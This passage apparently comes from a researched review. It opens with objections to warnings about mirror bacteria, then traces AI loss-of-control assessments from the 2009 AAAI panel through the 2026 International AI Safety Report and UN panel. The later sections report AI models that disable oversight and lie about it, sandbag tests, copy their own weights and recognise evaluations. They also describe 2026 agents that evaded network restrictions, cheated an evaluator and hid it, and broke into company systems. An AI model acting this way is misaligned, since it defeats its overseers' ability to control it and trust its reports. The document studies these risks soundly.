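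Another objection is that some predators might be able to eat mirror cells. The forum post *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation* argues this, citing natural enzymes that convert amino acids from one handedness to the other. A commenter pointed out that the technical report discusses both predation and the use of mirror nutrients. The Science article described mirror bacteria in one place as "likely to evade predation" by viruses and many other predators, and in another as bacteria that "may be resistant" to being eaten by many predators. It did not claim that nothing could eat them, so the disagreement is partly about degree.

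### Would the immune system really miss it?

The technical report acknowledges that some defences could still work. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025) lists several that the report considers less sensitive to handedness, including one branch of the complement system, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes, and certain small proteins that kill bacteria. It is uncertain whether the cells that swallow and digest microbes could deal with a mirror bacterium. In a letter responding to the Science article, Derda and colleagues proposed studying glycans, the sugars that coat every cell, because the immune system might recognise mirror versions of them. The workshop proceedings also cite research suggesting that some antibodies preferentially bind right-handed amino acids over left-handed ones.

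None of this evidence comes from a living mirror cell, and a mirror bacterium that the immune system partly recognized could still cause harm. According to slides from the National Academies workshop, complete immune evasion could lead to sepsis, and partial evasion could lead to long-lasting infection and chronic disease. A bacterium that caused chronic disease in a few species would be a serious problem, but not the catastrophe that the Science article described. The immune objections are therefore better grounds for lowering the estimate of expected harm than for ruling harm out.

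### The medical objection

Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and tends not to mount an immune response to them. Michael Jewett of Stanford, who helped plan the workshop, called these "stealth" benefits and noted that the same properties raise the questions about risk. Some chemists fear that a ban on mirror life would spread to this work. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on research into mirror drugs, or on most research into synthetic cells, but they proposed preventing the production of certain large sets of components and considering whether to monitor purchases of some materials.

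Deciding which research a ban should cover is difficult. The 2025 article *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warned that funders could interpret a vague ban as covering any research that might someday help to build a mirror bacterium, which could stifle biochemistry more broadly. Charo pointed to earlier bans on human cloning, some of which covered harmless laboratory work because legislators had defined cloning badly. The medical objection is therefore strong against a loosely worded ban but weak against a ban on creating mirror bacteria, because the drugs do not require them.

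### Experiments that bring the danger closer

In 1979 biologists tested a fear about recombinant DNA by feeding mice weakened bacteria that carried the genes of a tumour virus. An equivalent test of the warning about mirror bacteria would require making one. If the warning is right, the experiment could cause the disaster. Even if the result seemed reassuring, others could copy and alter the method used to make the bacterium.

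Less direct research poses a milder form of the same problem, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, describes in a report summarised by Longterm Wiki. Governments want more evidence before they regulate, but gathering it could speed up the threat. The Centre proposes a way to separate research that helps people prepare from research that could be misused, and identifies gaps in knowledge that scientists can investigate safely.

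Researchers can safely study much of the ecological dispute. They can measure how many ordinary bacteria die from viruses and predators in different waters and soils without making anything new. Workshop participants also suggested testing agreed mirror components on animals or lab-grown tissue. Adamala and colleagues support studies of how mirror molecules affect the immune system, as long as nobody makes mirror bacteria or their key precursors.

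Such experiments can weaken or strengthen one link in the argument at a time. If animals produced plenty of effective antibodies against mirror proteins, the case for immune evasion would be weaker, but if they did not, other defences might still stop a whole cell. Critics of a ban may then reasonably ask what evidence would be enough to lift it. Charo made a similar point about the moratorium on heritable genome editing that the organisers of a 2015 summit had proposed. It was to last until society reached a consensus, which the organisers never defined. She said that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a veiled call for prohibition.

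One possible answer is to agree in advance on technical milestones at which work would stop for a review, as the article in Issues in Science and Technology recommends. At the workshop, Smith also asked for unambiguous stopping points. Kalra and colleagues are doubtful about governance that adapts as the science develops, because they expect few reliable warning signs before the first organism exists. Milestones would mostly help with laboratories that publish their results and depend on public grants, and much less with a secret programme. Neither Smith's proposal nor the article settles where the stopping points should be.

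## AI researchers review loss of control, 2008 to 2025

In 2008, AI researchers convened their first panel on whether people could lose control of AI systems, partly in response to warnings that came mostly from outside the profession. The warnings about mirror bacteria, by contrast, came from biologists criticising a goal of their own field. AI researchers have returned to the subject several times since, and some of the same people have often taken part.

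### The panel of 2008

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. Under its terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, the panel was to review and respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. It was also to consider the timing of possible successes in AI, including machines that matched or surpassed human intelligence, and the value of guidelines for research.

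The terms traced the concern to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularised a similar idea as the "singularity".

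Public attention was another reason for the study. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) mentions a book and a forthcoming film, both called *The Singularity Is Near*, and reports that some panellists thought non-experts had come to see the matter as urgent.

The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and the other chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Almost all were AI researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, was one of the few with a background in another discipline. None of the writers best known for the warning, such as Vinge or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a member. But the panel did include David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago who thought that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves. He told a Pittsburgh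 newspaper that this would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

McAllester chaired the subgroup on the pace of AI and concerns about control, Milind Tambe the one on disruptive advances in the shorter term, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman said they chose it mainly because it was a fabulous place to reflect, and partly for the symbolism. They hoped to write something as crisp as the biologists' report but thought the two situations very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium, soon after a sudden advance, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

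The panel presented its work in July 2009 at a conference in Pasadena, in a one-hour session announced in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later the New York Times ran an article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", according to the press list in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel's written report came out in August, and its message was nearly the opposite of that headline.

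### Scepticism without an argument

In the interim report, which is only a few pages long, Horvitz and Selman described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on control suggested telling people outside the field that these radical outcomes were unlikely, and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

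The report does not contain that rationale. It gives no probability for a loss of control and no period during which one was unlikely, although the terms of reference had asked about timing. It comes closest to a reason at the end, where Horvitz and Selman explain why they chose Asilomar and remark that AI scientists themselves found the field's progress "somewhat disappointing". Slow progress is a fair reason to expect no superhuman machine soon, but it has no bearing on whether people could control one if it were eventually built.

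The panel could have made a real argument. Suppose that a machine's first redesign of itself raises its ability by an amount g, and that each later redesign gains r times as much as the one before. After n redesigns,

total gain = g × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = g × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If the first gain is 10% of the machine's original ability and r is 0.5, the total gain never exceeds 20%. If r is 1.5, ten redesigns add more than 1,100%. These figures are invented and the model is crude, but it shows that a sceptic would need to establish that improvements become harder to find faster than the machine becomes better at finding them. Some panellists wanted roughly this kind of work. They recommended defining "intelligence explosion" more carefully and separating its possible forms, so that researchers could better understand how likely each was.

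That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the advice on outreach. If researchers still needed technical work to learn how likely an intelligence explosion was, it was too early to assure the public that one was unlikely.

Horvitz and Selman also grouped the concern with fiction. They described the panel as sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", and they attributed public fear to novels and films about robots that escape control. They mentioned that members had read earlier work on the intelligence explosion, but they neither named Good nor identified a mistake in his reasoning. Someone who read only this report could easily have thought the idea came from films.

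The subgroup's other advice was more useful. Its members agreed that research into understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex computer systems was valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes. Such research would help whether or not the sceptics were right. Verifying a system here means showing that it will stay within set limits in every situation it might meet, whereas testing covers only the situations that somebody tried.

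The document is weaker than a consensus report because the panel's two chairs wrote it as an interim summary, and it does not mention a vote by the members or outside review. It is therefore fair to say that the chairs reported overall scepticism, but not that AAAI concluded that loss of control is unlikely.

### What the members said later

A reader of the interim report emailed McAllester, who chaired the subgroup responsible for the reassurance, to ask whether anyone had made progress in sharing the rationale for it. McAllester did not fully share the reassurance himself. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that a chain reaction of self-improving AI in the next few decades "should not be dismissed". He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

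Horvitz was also less certain than the report suggests. He told an interviewer that expecting a virtual receptionist to develop into something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But when the interviewer asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that both the panel's views and his own feelings were mixed.

Two other members later described the discussion in slides. Barbara Grosz of Harvard, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), listed among the panel's findings that AI researchers disagreed about the potential for loss of control. The interim report did not mention this disagreement. Grosz also listed technical surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities, and gave deep learning as the example. Hindsight may have influenced that example, since Selman noted in *Intelligence Explosion* that nobody had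 predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

Selman's slides come closest to supplying the missing reasons. He recalls a general feeling in 2009 that developments required careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. For decades, researchers working on planning and reasoning had assumed that some other system would supply this sensory information, and now one could. The scepticism of 2009 seems to have rested mostly on the state of the technology, which is a good basis for forecasting a few years ahead.

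Horvitz and Selman seem never to have published a final report. When they reprinted the interim version in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* (Horvitz and Selman 2012), they wrote that the final one had not yet appeared, and AAAI's page on the study still offers only the interim report and a set of slides. The book printed two replies. AI researcher Itamar Arel thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He named deep learning as a promising line of work and warned that dismissing human-level AI "may prove one day to be a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was much milder, and agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines is important.

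Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was harsher in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He introduced the panel as an example right after describing "AI risk deniers", who reject even concerns about systems already in use. This is unfair to a panel that asked for research on verification and warned about malicious software. He argued more convincingly that people who know how to build AI do not necessarily know how to make it safe, just as an expert on cement may know little about emergency exits. He also argued that researchers whose careers and funding depend on AI will find it hard to judge its dangers. The same could be said of people whose funding depends on the danger, which is a reason to include both groups on a panel.

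### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz thought the questions raised in 2009 needed more than one meeting. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). A standing committee appoints a new panel every five years, and each panel reviews progress since the previous report, which gives it a chance to correct earlier misjudgements.

Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, proposed 18 topics for the study, including loss of control. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise and what research would reduce the risk. He suggested that studies might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or show how to make them less likely. But he predicted that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably continue to outweigh the concerns. Another of his topics was whether anxiety about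 control might slow or stop important research.

The standing committee gave the first panel a much narrower subject. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covers the likely effects of AI on a typical North American city in eight areas, including transport, health care and entertainment. The focus on a city excluded military uses, and loss of control was not one of the eight areas. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin led the 17 panellists. Five of them had served on the 2009 panel, as had four of the seven members of the standing committee. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not independent confirmation.

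The panel still gave a verdict, finding "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Unlike the 2009 report, this one gave reasons and a rough time frame, the period to 2030. Nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals of its own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to in the near future. Existing systems were also specialised, and each new application took years of research and "careful, unique construction".

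Elsewhere the panel made the stronger claim that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Its survey of eight areas of city life gave it no basis for a claim about what is possible. In an article that the website gotcha! reposted, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who leads an organisation concerned with such risks, called the panel's claim controversial and said some AI researchers found it too pessimistic. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that the threat was not imminent but questioned whether the report was too rosy.

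The panel was bolder about benefits, expecting self-driving vehicles to make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete in the typical city within 15 years. With four years left, that looks very unlikely. The panel's main reason for not being alarmed became outdated even sooner, because a single language model can now do many kinds of work for which researchers in 2016 would have built separate systems.

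The second panel, led by Michael Littman of Brown University, published its report in 2021. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* dealt mostly with harms already visible, such as disinformation, discrimination and too much faith in technical solutions. But it also said that the prospect of losing meaningful control becomes more worrying as AI grows more capable and society relies on it more. The change was modest, but the panel no longer treated loss of control as a fantasy to correct.

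### The panel and survey of 2025

AAAI returned to the subject under another president, Francesca Rossi of IBM. Rossi and 24 invited researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and published a report on 17 topics (AAAI 2025). Seven of these researchers had served on the 2009 panel, including Horvitz and Selman. This time, people worried about loss of control had prominent roles. Russell wrote the chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had become one of the best-known people warning of the danger, contributed to the chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

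Conitzer and Russell made the argument that the 2009 interim report had omitted. People find it hard to state exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. A very capable machine with a badly stated objective would pursue that objective rather than what people had meant. Staying in operation and acquiring resources would help it achieve almost any objective, so it would tend to resist correction. If it were more capable than people, they could not stop it.

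Conitzer and Russell wrote that self-preservation and acquiring resources are "logical necessities" for almost any objective. This seems too strong, since a system with a small task and a short deadline would gain little from either. They described the outcome as very likely once machines are more capable than people, but gave no probability or date, so their chapter is no more precise on these points than the 2009 report. Unlike the report, though, the chapter lets a critic see which step of the argument to attack.

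Conitzer and Russell's chapter also links the earlier scepticism to AI's "winters", periods when funding and respect collapsed after researchers had promised too much. In their account, researchers learned to leave speculation about the future to philosophers such as Bostrom. If this is right, the scepticism of 2009 came partly from professional caution about bold claims. Such caution can protect a field's reputation, but it doesn't show that a particular bold claim is false.

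Conitzer and Russell still listed as an open question whether anyone can formally verify that a system meets safety requirements, or whether this is "hopeless in the age of neural networks". They also listed the question of what the early warning signs of a system escaping control might be. Karen Myers of SRI International, who wrote the chapter on evaluation, considered modern systems too general and complex to test exhaustively. In the accompanying survey, 75% of those who answered on evaluation agreed that a lack of rigour was holding back AI research.

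Of that survey's 475 respondents, about 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. They volunteered and chose which topics to answer questions on, so the survey's results do not represent AI researchers in general. The published figures for ethics and safety are nearly all multiples of 1/160, such as 49.38% and 71.88%, which suggests that only about 160 people answered those questions. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points.

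The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* brought the results on AGI to a wider audience. Van der Weij noted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that respondents also had to choose between safety and speed.

| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
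| Whether to pause research until safety mechanisms are in place | 70% opposed a pause |
| Whether the public should control AGI that private companies develop | 82% were in favour |
| Which should come first | 77% chose AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, 23% the direct pursuit of AGI |
| How to deal with AI safety | 72% supported technical research, 61% regulation |
| Whether people working on short-term and long-term concerns should coordinate better | 56% agreed |

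The first result concerns only one route to AGI, so it does not show that researchers are not worried, although people often cite it as evidence of this. Someone who doubts that larger versions of current models will be enough may still expect a new method to succeed soon. Opposition to a pause does not show that respondents thought the research safe, since they may have thought a pause unworkable. None of these questions was about how likely a loss of control was, so the survey cannot show whether the scepticism of 2009 had survived. The support for public control and for putting risk before speed does suggest that respondents took the consequences of AGI seriously.

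The panel's members continued the discussion publicly in a series of videos, which AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduced that December. The first video was about AGI.

### The 2009 report in hindsight

The scepticism of 2009 was right as a near-term forecast, since no intelligence explosion or large-scale loss of control occurred in the next 15 years. It deserves limited credit, because many of the people who were worried did not expect one so soon either; McAllester, for example, had spoken of the next few decades. The panel was worse at judging the pace of the field. By Selman's account, its picture of slow and graceful progress was out of date within about five years.

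Nothing that has happened since refutes the panel's view of the long run, but it remains an opinion because the report contains no reasoning that new evidence could strengthen or weaken. Government-backed reviews since 2024 have had to start again. The report's worst mistake was advising scientists to reassure the public, since several of the panel's own members were not confident themselves.

The subgroup on shorter-term challenges did much better. It imagined malicious software that would use AI to study individuals and organisations over a long period, from many sources of information, and then act against them "in a sophisticated and potentially secretive manner". Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, so this hazard was speculative too. They treated the absence of past cases as a reason to prepare, and recommended research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before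 any evidence of the crime appeared.

By 2025 much of this had come true. Conitzer and Russell described romance scams in which AI changes the swindler's face during a live video call, and fake recordings that people could hardly tell from real ones. In 2009 the subgroup on ethics had also asked what would follow from machines that seem to care about people but have no feelings. In 2024 a mother sued the maker of a chatbot over her son's suicide. The 2025 report cites the case in its discussion of whether systems aimed at children need an ethical review.

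In all these examples of deception, the panel pictured people using AI against other people. The interim report does not discuss AI systems that mislead their own developers or attack targets nobody told them to attack. It treats malicious software as a short-term crime problem and loss of control as a remote and radical idea. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests at OpenAI in 2026 do not fit neatly into either category.

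## International reviews of AI loss of control, 2024 to 2026

AAAI and AI100 asked AI researchers to assess their own field. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, held at Bletchley Park in England. An interim version appeared in 2024, and full editions followed in 2025 and 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who contributed to AAAI's 2025 report, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel.

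### Who answers for the safety report

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) credits 75 experts as contributors. A later edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits more than 100, of whom just over 30 wrote the text and the rest advised or reviewed.

The best-known group of advisers is the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by some 30 countries and by organisations such as the European Union and the UN. In 2026 the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers decided which comments to use. Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, although under its disclaimer the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor or any government. Members of an American academy committee, by contrast, have to approve their report. Because the safety report is a synthesis of research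 for which one person is responsible, it would be wrong to cite a sentence from it as the agreed position of 30 governments or 100 experts.

The arrangement did bring in people who disagree. Contributors to the 2026 edition included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of the danger for years, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who have argued that AI is a more ordinary technology. OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and other companies also commented on the draft.

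The report makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments with different policies to support it. The United States, however, is not among the nominating countries listed in the 2026 edition, although a US Department of Commerce official sat on the advisory panel in 2024. This is a serious gap because American companies build most of the leading AI systems.

The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Loss of control therefore makes up a larger share of the risks discussed, which a reader could mistake for a sign that the danger has grown.

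### The same verdict in three versions

Each version has a section on loss of control. The definition, the conditions and the wording of the verdict changed each time.

| | Interim version, May 2024 | Full edition, January 2025 | Full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What loss of control means | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
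| What would bring it about | Pressure to hand decisions to AI, together with weak methods of controlling it | Systems that can undermine control, and that use this ability | Systems that can undermine control, tend to do so, and have the opportunity |
| Existing systems | The risk "appears negligible" | "Experts agree" that their capabilities are too limited for any meaningful risk | They show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level required |
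| How experts rate the likelihood | Implausible, low or likely | Implausible, modest or likely | Implausible, or likely enough to deserve attention |

Bengio's teams concluded each time that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but their wording became less reassuring as the systems improved. The reports described the middle group of experts as considering loss of control "low-likelihood" in 2024 and "modest-likelihood" in 2025. Neither report gave a number for its term, so readers cannot tell whether the experts' views changed or just the description of them.

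In 2024 Bengio said there were no numbers because researchers had no agreed method of estimating how likely a loss of control was. Expert opinion could offer some guidance but could not replace the missing research. This is a more useful way to report disagreement than the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism" because it explains why the disagreement persists.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) comes closest to a forecast. It does not rule out AI systems acquiring the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but calls this unlikely if progress is slower. Readers can later check this forecast, at least in part, by looking at how fast AI has progressed.

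The 2025 International AI Safety Report also handled one piece of evidence less carefully than the 2024 interim version. Several hundred researchers and company leaders had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The interim version noted that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control, whereas the 2025 edition presented loss of control as one of the concerns behind it. Some signatories certainly had that concern, but others may have been thinking of people using AI to make weapons.

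The 2026 edition also narrowed its discussion of loss of control. The 2025 edition had distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems work against the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions and stop checking them, because the systems are too fast or opaque to follow or because people trust them too much. The 2025 edition noted that passive loss of control had received particularly little study. The 2026 edition set it aside in a footnote and partly covered similar scenarios in a separate section on human autonomy. The reassuring verdict on existing systems therefore applies only to active loss of control.

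### Why a system might resist control

A system that could escape control would not necessarily do so. Most arguments that it might are about misalignment, where a system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend.

Misalignment can come from rewarding the wrong thing. The 2025 edition describes a study in which researchers trained an AI system to summarize texts, using ratings from people who had little time. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often contained invented quotations that the raters took for real. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Researchers rewarded a program for picking up a coin that always lay in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot.

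These are ordinary faults, and neither system tried to escape. The connection with loss of control comes from a mathematical argument. Suppose a system could end up in any of ten situations, one of which is being switched off, and its goal is to reach one of the ten, picked at random. It then has a reason to avoid being switched off under 90% of the possible goals. With 1,000 possible situations, the share is 99.9%.

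The weak point of the mathematical argument is its assumption that a system's goals are chosen at random. Developers train systems towards some goals and away from others. If training reliably produced systems that preferred to switch off when asked, the number of other possible goals would not matter. Bengio raised this objection in 2024, and the 2025 edition repeated it, adding that the mathematics relies on the concept of a system's "goals", which researchers do not understand well and cannot directly observe in current models.

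In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues relied more on experiments. A model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about doing so when researchers questioned it. Some models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

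These results show that models can produce such behaviour, but the researchers designed the situations to elicit it, and an instruction to succeed "at all costs" strongly encourages it. The experiments do not show how often a model would do the same in ordinary use. The models also lost track of long tasks, adapted poorly to unexpected obstacles, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers from a cloud provider.

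The 2026 review added one condition, opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot that cannot start new computers has little chance of copying itself, even if it runs on the same model as an agent that manages a data centre.

### When models recognise a test

The 2026 edition reports that leading models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, which is its most important finding for a review panel. During one test, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model raised the possibility of deliberately doing badly so that the company would release it. Bengio's team had reported early evidence of this problem in October 2025, in the first of two short updates between editions. The second update, in November, dealt with technical safeguards and risk management.

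If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a good result is weak evidence that it is aligned. Suppose one model in ten is misaligned and aligned models always pass. If misaligned models pass only one time in ten, a pass reduces the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 1%. If they recognise the test and pass nine times in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%.

Bengio and colleagues report that training models not to evade oversight reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it, and that penalising it can teach a model to hide it from monitors. More testing therefore does not necessarily produce better evidence.

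### The UN panel and its preliminary report

The UN panel has a more formal basis than the safety report. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, and its 40 members serve as individuals. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

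The panel is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. According to SpaceDaily, Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality". Engineers would have to do that work, since a panel that reviews evidence can only report whether they have succeeded.

The members had less than four months between their first meeting on 3 March 2026 and the release of their preliminary report on 1 July. They also had to cover much more than the safety report does. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

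The panel found that reliable methods for controlling AI are lacking. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel warned that there is "no scientific guarantee" that AI will remain under human control. It also linked the danger to AI systems' capacity to act on their own. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, described the risk as one of losing control over AI systems "as they become increasingly autonomous, and deceptive".

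The lack of a guarantee is a modest finding, since scientists can rarely guarantee that a complex technology is safe. The collider physicists could not offer certainty, but they had measurements and several lines of argument showing that disaster was extremely unlikely. The panel's finding is more worrying if it means that nobody has a comparable argument for AI. The safety report suggests this is so, since it describes misalignment as an open scientific problem. Rudaw also reported that the panel found some AI systems had resisted being shut down. How much this matters depends on whether it happened in ordinary use or in an experiment designed to provoke it.

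The UN panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, which excludes some of the areas where loss of control could do the most damage, such as weapons and systems that warn of an attack. In 2024, Bengio mentioned military decisions as one area where handing authority to AI could be a concern, but he could not take up the subject as the panel's co-chair.

### The evidence dilemma

Both reviews describe their purpose in terms of the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early must rely on weak evidence and may adopt rules that do not work and are hard to remove. Governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting is safe only if

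time between clear evidence and serious harm > time needed to prepare

For most technologies, the warning period is long. A drug with an unexpected side effect harms some patients, doctors report it, and regulators withdraw the drug before it harms many more. For loss of control, the warning might be short and hard to recognise, and preparing might include solving technical problems that researchers have worked on for years. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers lack detailed accounts of how a loss of control might happen, and do not know at what point a model would be dangerous enough to require safeguards.

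The pace of change makes the dilemma worse. Le Poidevin reported the UN panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over a year this comes to a factor of

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 for the slower rate, or 2^(12/4) = 8 for the faster one

A panel that reports once a year therefore describes systems that may soon be far behind the newest ones. The 2026 safety report appeared in February and used research published before December 2025. It estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks about half an hour long, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. That increase roughly matches the slower rate.

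Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma as including the harms of acting too early as well as too late, but the UN panel's announcement, as Xinhua quoted it, mentions only the danger of acting too late. The dilemma leaves open whether to act now, although someone who reads only the announcement's version could take it as an argument for doing so. The harm of acting early depends on the action. Requiring companies to report incidents is cheap and would be useful even if loss of control proved impossible, whereas stopping all development would be very expensive if the fear was mistaken.

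The dilemma also assumes that clear evidence will eventually arrive, but it might not if models can recognise tests. The 2025 edition called a system "deceptively aligned" if it only appears to share its overseers' aims. It warned that waiting for evidence might not leave enough time to act if such systems became common while AI progressed extremely rapidly. It added that researchers had mostly studied this behaviour in artificial settings.

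### The incidents of 2026

Within months of the 2026 edition, events tested its findings. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described them in its first thematic brief, which its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around restrictions on their network access. They communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

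*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* in August that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had got out of internal tests and broken into companies' systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) examined four such cases. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of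 the four cases.

Observers quoted by Booth called the OpenAI incident the first real case of a loss-of-control scenario. Whether they were right depends on the definition of loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares the safety report's definition with a broader one from the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. The UN brief gives its own definition.

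| Source of the definition | What it requires | Does the OpenAI incident qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report, 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain the agents | No, because people stopped them |
| Safety report, 2025 and 2026 | No clear path to regaining control, or only at extreme cost | No, for the same reason |
| EU code of practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably, for a time |
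| UN brief, 2026 | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system | Arguably, for a time |

The last two answers depend partly on how the word "or" is read. The incident does not qualify if people must be unable to do any of the three things, because OpenAI could still stop the agents, but it does if failing at one is enough, because the restrictions did not reliably constrain the agents. The UN panel avoided the problem by calling the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control, which seems the most accurate description. The four Anthropic cases fit even less well, because a mistake in Anthropic's own setup had given the models their access.

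After the attacks on Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that a group of agents had taken control of an entire cluster of its research servers. This part of the incident is harder to classify because, as Lovely (2026) complained in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, the company had not explained what taking control meant. It was a security breach if staff could have switched the servers off at any moment, but closer to a real, though temporary, loss of control if they could not do so for some hours.

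The safety report's main conclusion therefore still held. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control as it defined the term, and even the newer systems of that summer did not cause one. But its description of the evidence was soon out of date. It said that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of the relevant capabilities in laboratory settings, and that models showing such behaviour typically failed in basic ways or were caught. By July, agents had evaded restrictions and broken into a real company's systems.

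The incidents also exposed a gap in the writers' account of opportunity, which dealt mainly with deployment, the stage at which people put a system to use. The writers had warned that tests might fail to detect dangerous capabilities before then. In the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, the tests themselves caused the harm, so a company that waited for test results before deciding where to deploy a model would already have run the risk.

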